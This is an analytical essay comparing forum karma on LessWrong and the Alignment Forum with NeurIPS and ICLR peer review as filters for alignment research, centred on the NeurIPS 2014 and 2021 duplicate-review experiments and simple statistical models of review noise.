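# Forum karma and conference peer review compared as filters for alignment research

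## How a conference and a forum each choose what gets read

AI alignment research studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, including systems more capable than their overseers. Much of this research reaches readers through machine learning conferences or online forums. Some authors submit papers to large conferences such as NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), where a few assigned reviewers read each paper and the conference accepts or rejects it. Others post their work on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, or on the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched for alignment researchers in 2018. Readers vote on the posts, and the weighted sum of their votes, called karma, moves a post up or down the page.

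Conference review and forum karma both rely on human judgement, so luck has some effect on what each selects. NeurIPS measured this effect in its own review process in 2014 and again in 2021 by sending a sample of papers to two sets of reviewers who did not know of each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that about half of the accepted list would change if the review were rerun. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on an alignment forum, so any comparison has to start from how the two systems work.

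### How NeurIPS decides on a paper

The rules below come from the current NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026). An author submits an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references and appendices, and picks a contribution type such as "Theory" or "Negative Results". Reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, and matching software uses the bids to assign three or four reviewers to each paper. An area chair, a more senior researcher, runs the review of each paper. Each senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs, and the program chairs oversee everyone. A paper's committee is the group of reviewers and chairs who together decide on one copy of it.

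Each reviewer writes a private review and scores the paper from 1 to 4 on each of quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The conference withholds authors' names from reviewers, but authors may post a signed preprint online, and the conference only tells reviewers not to look for it.

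NeurIPS reviewers had from May 29 to June 25, 2026 to write their reviews, according to the calendar for its datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026), which follows the same timetable as the main track. The area chair then wrote a first meta-review, a short synthesis that tells the authors which criticisms matter. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) presents this new step as a pilot. Authors received the reviews and meta-review on July 22 and had five days to reply. They could write up to 10,000 characters per review but could not submit a revised paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continued for another week without the authors.

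Finally, the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection and discusses the decisions with the senior area chair. The area chair considers the reviewers' scores but may overrule even unanimous reviewers, though the justification should then be as thorough as a full review. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the program chairs recall often siding with area chairs who argued for a paper against its reviewers, and rejecting some highly rated papers after an area chair found serious problems late in the process.

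In 2025, the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 papers and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%. In 2021, it accepted 25.6% of 9,122. No rule sets this rate. NeurIPS tells reviewers they need not match it, and the 2025 chairs say venue space played a negligible role. Still, the rate barely moved while submissions more than doubled, so in practice the conference accepts about the top quarter of submissions.

### How a post gains karma

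Established users can publish a LessWrong post without any review of its content. Moderators then sort it into "Frontpage", which readers see by default, or "Personal blogpost", which they mostly have to seek out. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, which is less specific than any question on the NeurIPS review form. The site automatically adds the author's own upvote. The front page ranks posts by a mix of karma and recency, so a post with many upvotes stays near the top for longer.

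Votes from users with more karma can count for more. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written. In the table of vote strengths by the LessWrong developer jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer and 2 points, the maximum, from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, starts at 1 point and rises to 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. A score of 30 could therefore come from thirty newcomers or from three strong votes by users with 25,000 karma. Users have been able to choose between normal and strong votes since June 2018. Before that, every vote counted at the voter's full strength.

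Comments have a separate agreement vote that doesn't affect karma, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. Research appears in posts, which have no agreement vote. A research post's karma therefore mixes readers' judgments of its quality with their agreement with its conclusions, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

The Alignment Forum has a smaller group of voters within LessWrong's. Its 2021 FAQ, *Welcome & FAQ!*, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Anyone else who submits there waits up to three days for a decision. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where it shows both ordinary karma and, beside an omega symbol, Alignment Forum karma. When someone with Forum voting rights votes on such a post, both totals change. Because the totals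 share voters, agreement between them is weak evidence that either one is repeatable.

A handful of LessWrong moderators also pick about three posts a week to curate, which is the closest the forum comes to an acceptance decision. A curated post gets a star and its own place on the homepage, and goes out by email to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, more than half of whom typically open it.

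The founders of the Alignment Forum meant voting to do a journal's job, so it is fair to compare karma with peer review. They listed "distributed rating of quality (i.e. 'peer review')" among their reasons for building a forum rather than the conference or journal that might have been the best choice in the past.

### Why the two are hard to compare

A conference accepts or rejects each paper, while karma is a score with no upper limit. This difference is easier to deal with than the others. One can treat the top quarter of posts by karma as accepted, or use the reviewers' average score instead of the acceptance decision.

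A conference paper on an obscure topic still gets three reviews, while a forum post on one may get six votes. In 2021, 99.7% of papers had at least three reviews when authors first saw them. Because karma is a sum of votes, it depends on how many people voted as well as what they thought of the post. The readers of a post on infinite ethics, for example, are mostly people who like the subject.

Conference reviewers and forum voters also differ in what they have seen before they judge. NeurIPS reviewers write their first review before the discussion in which they read the others. Their final scores are less independent. The 2025 chairs noticed reviewers who raised a score just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair. On LessWrong, the score appears above the text, so nearly every voter knows the running total before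 reading, and experiments on other sites show that votes people have seen can influence the votes they cast.

A post titled *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment* objects to this layout and proposes moving the scores below the text of comments or hiding them for the first hour. Someone on the LessWrong side replied that readers skip most of what they scroll past and need some measure of quality to decide what to open. The same person admits to voting with the total in mind. A post that falls to −5 disappears from the default lists, so this voter sometimes strongly upvotes a post that seems to have been unlucky early on, and often takes the vote back once others have upvoted it. This is sensible, but it means that some votes are corrections to the score and carry little independent opinion of the post.

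A conference decides on a submission once, whereas a post's karma can keep changing for years, and curation may bring the post a large new audience during that time. Anyone measuring how repeatable karma is therefore has to specify the date on which it is recorded.

### A model of a score

It helps to split a score into parts according to what would happen if the judging were run again, with the same item, the same rules and fresh judges from the same pool. For item $i$ in run $r$, with $n$ judges:

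$$S_{ir} = Q_i + B_i + P_{ir} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E_{irj}$$

$Q$ is the item's quality, the thing the score is supposed to track.

$B$ is shared bias, an error common to the whole pool of judges, so it recurs in every rerun. One example is a preference for fashionable subjects. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that unfashionable ones "should be treated fairly but often aren't". If reviewers came to rely on one language model, its blind spots would also become part of $B$. The 2026 handbook describes a planned experiment in which each reviewer may use a supplied model on some papers and none on others. On a forum, $B$ would include a bias toward well-known authors, because voters can see their names.

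$P$ is path luck, which is the same for all the judges in one run but is drawn again for the next. A forum post has good path luck if two generous strong votes arrive in its first hour, or if it appears on a slow day. A conference paper is also subject to path luck, because one area chair shapes its whole discussion and a rerun would bring in a different one.

$E$ is the error of a single judge, from haste, mood, misreading or private taste. These errors partly cancel when many people judge, and the variance of the average of $n$ judges' errors is $\sigma_E^2/n$. Adding judges does not reduce $P$ or $B$. When votes have unequal weights, the effective number of judges is smaller than the number of voters. If twenty people cast 1-point votes and two cast 10-point votes, with independent and equally large errors, the effective number is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2 = 40^2/220$, or about 7, where $w$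 is the weight of each vote.

Karma is a sum of votes and the formula uses an average, so comparing them requires a common scale. The effect of audience size then belongs in $B$ if the topic always draws a crowd, or in $P$ if the crowd came by chance.

Noise, in this vocabulary, is $P$ and the averaged $E$ together: whatever would change on a rerun. If the four parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between the scores from two runs is

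$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_P^2+\sigma_E^2/n}$$

This rerun correlation measures how consistent a filter's results are. Shared bias is in the numerator, so it raises the correlation and makes the filter look better. For example, a conference that ranked papers by the length of their titles would have a rerun correlation of 1.

Accuracy is how closely the scores track quality, measured by the correlation between $S$ and $Q$, which is $\sqrt{\rho\,\sigma_Q^2/(\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2)}$. This cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, so a very noisy filter cannot be accurate, but a repeatable one may still be inaccurate. The table uses invented numbers to show how much repeatability and accuracy can differ. Individual judges have an error variance of 3 in both columns.

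| Variance from | Three reviewers | Sixty equal voters |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared bias | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Path luck | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Averaged individual error | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| **Rerun correlation** | **0.50** | **0.80** |
| **Correlation with quality** | **0.63** | **0.63** |

The voters are far more consistent than the reviewers but no better at finding good work. Rerunning the judging would show the difference in the first bold row but miss the bias behind it, because a rerun detects $P$ and $E$ but not $B$. Detecting $B$ requires an outside measure of quality, such as a judgement made years later by different people.

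### The trouble with "quality"

The model treats $Q$ as a single number that exists before anyone judges, but people who run these systems doubt that. NeurIPS now tells reviewers to interpret "quality" differently for different types of contribution. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a 2021 survey in which co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, though they knew the papers as well as anyone could. Beygelzimer and colleagues take this as a sign that measuring a paper's merit objectively is inherently difficult, and perhaps impossible.

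The forums have a version of the same problem. During the Alignment Forum's open beta, its organisers asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of content, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4 and typical forecasting of advanced AI averaged 2.2. Voters with those tastes would mark down a forecasting post in every rerun. If karma is supposed to measure what members want more of, that preference is part of $Q$. If it is supposed to measure how much a piece of work helps to make AI safe, some of the gap may be $B$, and counting votes can't show how much. The model also treats honest disagreement as noise. When one reader prizes a speculative new idea and another wants experiments, the difference between them goes into $E$, even if neither has made a mistake.

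## The NeurIPS experiments that reviewed the same papers twice

Researchers had rerun peer review on a small scale decades before NeurIPS did. In 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published a test of grant review at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which the NSF had funded, and had new reviewers rate them. In *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, Harnad (1985) reports that the correlations between the old and new average ratings were 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields. Cole and colleagues described the result more dramatically, writing that the new reviews would "reverse" a quarter of the NSF's decisions and that a proposal's fate was about half luck.

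Harnad objected to the word "reversal" because the new reviewers had made no funding decisions. Cole and colleagues had ranked the fifty proposals in each field by average rating, once for each set of reviewers, and counted those that fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. That count follows from the correlation and adds no information. The same data can be reported as a correlation of 0.6, which sounds respectable, or as a 25% reversal rate, which sounds alarming. People have likewise read the NeurIPS results as either respectable or alarming.

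For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci took one article from each of 12 well-regarded psychology journals, all by researchers at prestigious American departments. They replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized a resubmission. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

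This result is hard to interpret because Peters and Ceci changed two things at once. The articles got new reviewers and no longer carried the names of famous departments, so the rejections could come from luck, a bias toward prestige, or both. The journals rejected about 80% of what they received, so rejecting articles at random at that rate would have turned down about seven of the nine. The reviewers turned down eight, which is no better, but nine articles are too few to show whether reviewers do better than chance. The NeurIPS experiments changed only the reviewers and used far more papers.

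### How NeurIPS split its reviewers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions to go through the whole review process twice. They split the reviewers into two halves at random, and split the area chairs by hand so that each half had the expertise it needed. One half handled the originals and the other the copies. Four papers dropped out before the end, leaving 166.

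The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but the area chairs did, and so did the authors, who had to answer two sets of reviews. Cortes and Lawrence had asked for no special treatment, but they concede that some area chairs may have been slightly kinder to these papers. Each half accepted about 25% of the duplicated papers, compared with 23.1% for the rest of the conference, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

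By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer and colleagues, that year's program chairs, again duplicated a random tenth of the submissions, but they split the reviewers separately for each paper. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided them at random between the two copies. The two area chairs worked under different senior area chairs. This time nobody on a duplicated paper's committees knew about the experiment, and the copies carried ID numbers from withdrawn submissions so that they would not stand out. Authors learned of the experiment just before they received their reviews, and the program chairs asked them to keep it confidential and to answer each set of reviews independently.

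In both years, the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee did, unless the program chairs decided that it had a fatal flaw. In 2021, this rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. The chairs rejected four papers that year that one committee had accepted, after deciding that each had a fatal flaw.

In each experiment, the two committees came from the same pool of reviewers and worked under the same program chairs, so the experiments measure noise in decisions but cannot detect biases that both committees share.

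### What the committees decided

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| **Disagreement** | **25.9%** | **23.0%** |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| **Share retained** | **50.6%** | **49.4%** |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
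| Correlation between average scores | 0.55 | 0.575 before discussion, 0.586 after |

The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews.

Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%. The actual figure, 25.9%, was about what people had expected, but it caused an uproar once people saw what it meant for the list of accepted papers.

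Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist, spelled this out in a blog post that week. Most submissions fail, so two committees can agree on most papers just by rejecting the same ones. Anyone who wants to know how much of the conference programme is luck should look only at the accepted papers. Every disputed paper is on exactly one of the two accepted lists, so if the committees disagree on a fraction $D$ of all papers and each accepts a fraction $p$, the part of each list that the other committee would replace is

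$$\frac{D}{2p}$$

For 2021 this is $0.230/(2 \times 0.227)$, or 50.6%. The share retained is the rest, 49.4%.

Price's own figure for 2014 was higher. He calculated that 57% of the accepted papers would change, assuming that each committee had met its target of accepting 22.5%, or 37 to 38 papers. John Langford, a machine learning researcher, rounded the 57% to 60% in a post for Communications of the ACM. The committees actually accepted 43 and 44 papers, which lowers the figure to about half.

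The correlation between the two committees' average scores is the rerun correlation in the previous section's model. For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence calculated it from scores adjusted for harsh and generous reviewers, and got 0.55 with a standard error of 0.065. In 2021, the correlation was 0.575 for the initial scores, which reviewers gave before they conferred, and 0.586 after the authors' replies and weeks of discussion. If discussion mostly corrected mistakes, the correlation should have risen noticeably more.

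Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked. In 2014, they also judged, yes or no, whether a paper was different enough to have a major impact, and the correlation between committees was only 0.27. Part of the drop probably comes from the coarser scale, which had two options instead of the quality score's ten. But the low agreement is consistent with the 2021 experiment, in which one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common.

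### "Improvement over chance" is Cohen's kappa

Two committees that each accepted a fraction $p$ of papers at random would disagree on $2p(1-p)$ of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The 2014 chairs used a round acceptance rate of 25%, which gives 37.5%. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe their 23.0% disagreement rate as a 35% improvement over the random baseline.

This improvement is in effect Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges. If $A$ is the observed rate of agreement and $A_c$ the rate expected by chance, with $D$ and $D_c$ the matching rates of disagreement, then

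$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c} = 1 - \frac{D}{D_c}$$

Kappa is 0 for two committees that accept papers independently at random and 1 for perfect agreement. For 2021, it is $1 - 0.230/0.351$, or about 0.34. For 2014, it is 0.31 using the chairs' round figure for the acceptance rate and 0.33 using the rates at which the two committees actually accepted papers.

In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49.4% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 14.9% for a paper that one committee rejected. Kappa here is the difference between those chances, 34.5 percentage points. One committee's decision therefore helped predict the other's, since accepted papers were more than three times as likely as rejected ones to be accepted by the other committee, but even their chance was only about one in two.

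Kappa is much lower than the score correlation of 0.586 because an accept-or-reject decision discards most of the information in a score. If one committee puts a paper just above the acceptance line and the other puts it just below, kappa counts this as a complete disagreement. The correlation is the better guide to whether the committees see the same differences between papers, but kappa is more relevant to an author waiting for a decision.

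Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, cites the NeurIPS results and calls a process that depends this much on which referees a paper gets "closer to a noisy lottery than to a measurement". This is fair for the accept-or-reject decision, since a kappa of 0.34 is nearer to 0 than to 1. Lorig proposes an open archive where approved readers vote on papers, much like the Alignment Forum. But noise in peer review is a reason to switch to votes only if votes are less noisy or better in some other way, and neither NeurIPS experiment tested voting. Lorig concedes that a raw vote might amplify the advantage of famous authors.

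Reducing noise also does not always improve reviewing. Price thinks that hiding authors' names from reviewers probably lowers consistency, because it removes a shared bias toward established researchers, but he favours it anyway. Cortes and Lawrence argue that since committees will always make mistakes, it is better for the mistakes to vary than for every committee to reject the same kind of paper. An author who was unlucky can then try again elsewhere. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 that had later appeared at another venue.

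### The most selective choices were the least repeatable

Langford pointed out that a stricter conference would almost certainly be more arbitrary. For example, if a conference accepted only one paper, a rerun would nearly always choose a different one. Beygelzimer and colleagues could check this on real decisions because area chairs had marked which of their decisions they were willing to have moved up or down.

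| Which papers count as accepted | Acceptance rate | Share retained | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 11.2% | 0.08 |
| All accepted papers except those marked "can be bumped down" | 16.0% | 36.8% | 0.25 |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 49.4% | 0.34 |
| The same, plus rejections marked "can be bumped up" | 34.4% | 57.3% | 0.35 |

If a committee accepted papers at random, the share retained would equal its acceptance rate, so some of the rise down the third column comes from the higher acceptance rate alone. Kappa, which corrects for this, is lower for the stricter rules and barely changes when the conference accepts a larger share of papers.

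The most striking result is in the top row. Most accepted papers only get a poster, but committees can recommend a few for a talk (an "oral") or a "spotlight". One set of committees chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with three in common, where chance alone would have given about one. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues note in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, their first account of the experiment, that the other side had rejected more than half of each side's spotlights outright, 13 of 25 and 13 of 23. The other committee accepted all six orals as posters.

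The full table of decisions also shows that a committee's honoured papers were hardly more likely than its ordinary posters to be accepted by the other committee, which took 28 of the 54 honoured copies (52%) and 170 of the 347 posters (49%). Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing papers to honour is more subjective because it depends on things besides the scores, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience. LessWrong's moderators make a similar choice when they curate posts, and a second group of moderators might well choose different ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

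Price offered a rough model of the luck involved, in which half of all submissions are reliably rejected and a coin flip decides the rest. Under this model, 12.5% of papers would be accepted by both committees, 25% by only one and 62.5% by neither. The 2014 figures were very close, at 13%, 26% and 61%. But Price showed that an opposite model, with a small group of certain acceptances and luck deciding the rest, could also fit, so the counts of accepted and rejected papers cannot separate the two. The fate of the 2021 spotlights slightly favors the coin-flip model, because if there was a group of certain acceptances that year, the committees did a poor job of picking it out for spotlights.

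### Why committees disagreed

After the 2021 decisions, the program chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for the papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and asked what had happened. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the respondent thought the other committee had been right.

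The written comments describe three situations. Some committees had felt more generous about a borderline paper. Others had real disagreements about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee had found a problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. I find this last kind less worrying than the word "noise" suggests.

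 A missed error has a right answer, and a committee that read more carefully, or had one more reviewer, could have found it.

Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% when the program chairs exclude borderline cases. They counted an acceptance and a rejection as consistent if the area chair had marked the acceptance "can be bumped down" or the rejection as one that could be bumped up. The 16.0% is not comparable with the chance figure of 35.1%, because two random committees would also disagree less under this rule.

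On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous. Unanimity among three or four people is weaker evidence than it seems. If every reviewer were equally likely to accept or reject a paper, two committees of three would reach opposite unanimous verdicts on one paper in 32, on average.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims and match those that made the same point. Only 34% of reviewers' claims had a counterpart in the other committee's reviews, even under a loose standard, so the committees were often judging different strengths and weaknesses. The seven or eight reviewers of a typical paper raised about 27 distinct issues, and 81% of issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

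Liu and colleagues also had a model check criticisms against 101 of the papers. Claims that both committees had raised held up no better than claims that only one had raised. Area chairs relayed 57% of the issues that three or more reviewers had mentioned and 6% of those that one had mentioned, regardless of whether the criticism was correct. The check used the final versions of the papers, so authors may have fixed some problems after the reviews. The sample also leaves out papers that both committees rejected. Even so, the results suggest that agreement between reviewers shouldn't be treated as a sign of accuracy.

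### How far to trust the figures

Each committee in the 2014 experiment accepted only about 43 papers, so the results give an imprecise estimate of the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share was between 38% and 64%. A similar calculation on the 2021 counts gives roughly 43% to 55%. Beygelzimer and colleagues correctly report no evidence that the process became noisier as the conference grew, but the 2014 range is so wide that consistency could have shifted by ten percentage points in either direction without anyone noticing.

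Authors may have distorted the 2021 results by putting more effort into the copy with better reviews. Some told the chairs they would do this. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. NeurIPS accepted two of those papers, so these extreme cases can explain only a few of the 203 disagreements. Milder favouritism may have been more common. Committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated copies and 25.8% of papers outside the experiment, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The chairs suspect that authors' behaviour caused the gap.

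The committees look more consistent than they were because the chairs counted the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although no committee had finished judging them. If those papers are excluded, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%, and kappa falls to 0.31. The share retained does not change, because it depends only on papers that at least one committee accepted. Both committees would probably have rejected most of the withdrawn papers, so the best estimate of disagreement is between 23.0% and 26.6%.

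Both experiments also predate the widespread use of language models in reviewing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML, another large machine learning conference, that allowed some reviewers limited use of a language model and banned it for others. The policy had almost no effect on papers' scores or on decisions. But the experiment compared averages, and two groups of reviewers can give the same average score even if one group agrees more than the other about individual papers. Many reviewers also ignored the rules, and 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a model. The AI reviewing experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 logs what consenting reviewers ask a model and what they then write, but by early December the organisers seemed to have published nothing about consistency.

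### A yardstick for other filters

Comparing karma with NeurIPS requires a way to turn a rerun correlation into a share retained. The conversion below is new arithmetic and not a finding from either experiment. It assumes that the scores from two runs follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that each set of scores is bell-shaped and the two rise together along a straight line. Each run accepts the top fraction $p$ of papers, those more than $t$ standard deviations above the average. If $\rho$ is the rerun correlation, the share retained is

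$$R(\rho) = p + \frac{1}{2\pi p}\int_0^{\arcsin \rho} \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{1+\sin\theta}\right)d\theta$$

With no correlation, the integral is zero and the share retained is just the acceptance rate, as in a lottery. For the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, $t$ is 0.748, and the formula gives these values:

| Rerun correlation | Share retained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7% |
| 0.30 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 46% |
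| 0.586 (NeurIPS 2021, final scores) | 51% |
| 0.64 | 55% |
| 0.80 | 66% |
| 0.90 | 76% |

The prediction for NeurIPS is close to the 49.4% that the committees retained. In the formula, 49.4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, so the decisions were about as noisy as the scores behind them. The formula is also reasonably accurate for the NSF proposals. With half of them above the line, a correlation of 0.62 implies that 29% would switch halves, while Cole and colleagues counted 25%.

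The yardstick does badly on orals and spotlights. If each committee had chosen its highest-scoring papers for these honours, the two committees should have had about seven picks in common instead of three, and the other committee should have accepted about three-quarters of one committee's picks instead of half. The yardstick works for a filter that ranks items by score and applies a cutoff, but it will overstate the consistency of a filter that lets people pick favourites on other grounds.

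Applying the table to karma requires two adjustments. A few posts collect enormous totals, so the scores are far from bell-shaped, and a correlation between raw totals would depend mostly on those posts. Taking logarithms or using ranks reduces the problem. The acceptance rate also has to match, because at the same correlation, two runs share a much smaller fraction of their choices when they accept less. At a rerun correlation of 0.80, two runs that each accepted about the top quarter would share about two-thirds of their choices, while two that each accepted the top 3% would share fewer than half.

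## What public review scores say about noise

Reviewing papers twice takes a lot of work, and NeurIPS has done it on a large scale only in 2014 and 2021. But ordinary review is already a small version of this experiment, because several people score each paper. If two reviewers of the same paper agree no more than two reviewers of different papers, their scores carry no information about the papers. The more they agree, the more one can expect a second set of reviewers to agree with the first. ICLR publishes its scores, including those of rejected papers, so anyone can measure this agreement.

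However, reviewers of the same paper share an area chair and a discussion, so they may agree for reasons that would not carry over to a second committee. This extra agreement is large.

### How much of a score is personal

NeurIPS chairs have long corrected scores for harsh and generous reviewers. In *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), a post from two days before that year's authors saw their reviews, Lawrence traces the practice to a model that John Platt built as an area chair in 2002. The 2014 version splits the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

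$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f$ is the view of the paper that all its reviewers share, $b$ is the reviewer's habit of scoring high or low, and $\epsilon$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The model treats each part as a draw from a normal distribution, so it estimates only an average and three variances. Different reviewers' scores for one paper are correlated only because they share $f$, and one reviewer's scores for different papers are correlated only because they share $b$. $\epsilon$ accounts for the remaining variation.

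From about 6,000 scores on a ten-point scale, Cortes and Lawrence estimated variances of 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for the reviewer's habitual harshness or generosity, and 1.27 for personal opinion. The reviewer's habit therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Calibration removes it, so the paper accounts for $1.28/(1.28+1.27)$, or 50%, of the variance in calibrated scores. They concluded that half of a typical reviewer's score comes from opinion that the other reviewers don't share.

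They call $f$ "objective quality", but in the earlier score model's terms, it contains shared bias ($B$) as well as quality ($Q$), and can also contain one committee's path luck ($P$).

### Testing the 50% figure

A single review is noisier than the average of several. If two single reviews of a paper correlate at $r$, then averaging $k$ independent reviews keeps the paper's share of the variance, $r$, and divides the rest, $1-r$, by $k$. Two such averages correlate at

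$$R = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from the theory of mental tests.

Cortes and Lawrence called the model's correlation of 0.50 consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviews, while 0.55 is the correlation between averages of at least three. With $r = 0.50$ and $k = 3$, the averages should have correlated at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages implies a single-review correlation of only 0.29, which would make about 70% of a calibrated score specific to the reviewer.

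Cortes and Lawrence do not report this test, which is new arithmetic, but their own simulation shows the same gap. They simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and a 50% personal share, and a second committee accepted 61% to 63% of the papers the first had accepted. For the real committees, the figure was about half. The yardstick in the previous section gives 62% for a rerun correlation of 0.75, so the simulated committees evidently agreed much more than the real ones did.

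Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The 0.55 comes from only 166 papers, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.65. Imperfect calibration doesn't explain the gap either, since the predicted correlation would still be 0.72 if the chairs hadn't adjusted the scores for reviewers' harshness at all. Some papers had more than three reviewers, which widens the gap.

A better explanation may be that the reviewers had already talked to each other. If the scores in the fit date from after the discussion, each committee's members had moved toward one another, and the fit attributed their agreement to the paper, although a second committee would not share it. Cortes and Lawrence do not state when the scores were recorded, so this is a guess, but data from ICLR show that the effect can be large. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses three dated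 copies of the ICLR 2023 scores. Its noise estimates imply that two reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.27 in the week ICLR released them, 0.31 two weeks later and 0.43 at the end. At NeurIPS 2021, discussion raised the correlation between separate committees' average scores by only about 0.01.

If this explanation is right, we can estimate how much of the variance in $f$ was specific to one committee. If we keep the three fitted variances and require the averages to correlate at 0.55, the 1.28 splits into about 0.94 shared by both committees and 0.34 specific to one. About a quarter of the "objective quality" would then be committee luck, and two reviews from different committees would correlate at 0.37. The 0.29 figure assumes that all the noise came from individual reviewers.

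In 2014, however, the correlation between the two committees' scores fell while late reviews were coming in and recovered during the discussion. Late reviews were shorter, less confident and slightly more generous, so discussion may have corrected some rushed judgements. But Cortes and Lawrence warn that the correlations are too uncertain to read much into these changes.

### Is ICLR becoming noisier?

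Two studies from autumn 2026 estimate noise at ICLR from public scores and seem to disagree about whether it is growing.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) covers 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025. Its statistical model assumes that each reviewer has an exact opinion on a continuous scale and reports the category it falls into. The category boundaries can vary by year to allow for ICLR's changes of rating scale. In most years, differences between papers accounted for 41% to 48% of the variation in opinion, with a high of 58% in 2017 and a low of 38% in 2021.

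Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and converted their scores into decisions with a rule fitted to ICLR's actual decisions. With each year's usual number of reviewers, the committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. The rate at NeurIPS 2021 was similar, at 23%, but chance alone would produce more disagreement at ICLR, which accepts about 40% of the papers that authors don't withdraw. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on 48% of papers at that acceptance rate. The simulated committees therefore disagreed about half as often as expected by chance, while the real ones at NeurIPS disagreed about two-thirds as often.

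Some of that difference comes from the method. Huang tested it on the 764 NeurIPS 2021 papers that both committees finished judging. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of them. With three reviewers per committee, the model predicted 24.0%, a gap small enough to be chance. With four, which was probably the usual number, it predicted 21.9%, which is too low. Adding some randomness to the chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%, so the error may come from the decision rule as well as the scores.

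The test is also better at detecting when the simulated reviewers are too consistent than when they are too inconsistent. When Huang made them much more consistent, with the paper accounting for 70% of the variation, disagreement fell to 11.5% and the model clearly failed. When the paper accounted for only 20%, disagreement was 25.6%, which fits the NeurIPS result well. Passing this test therefore does not show that real reviewers are as consistent as the model assumes.

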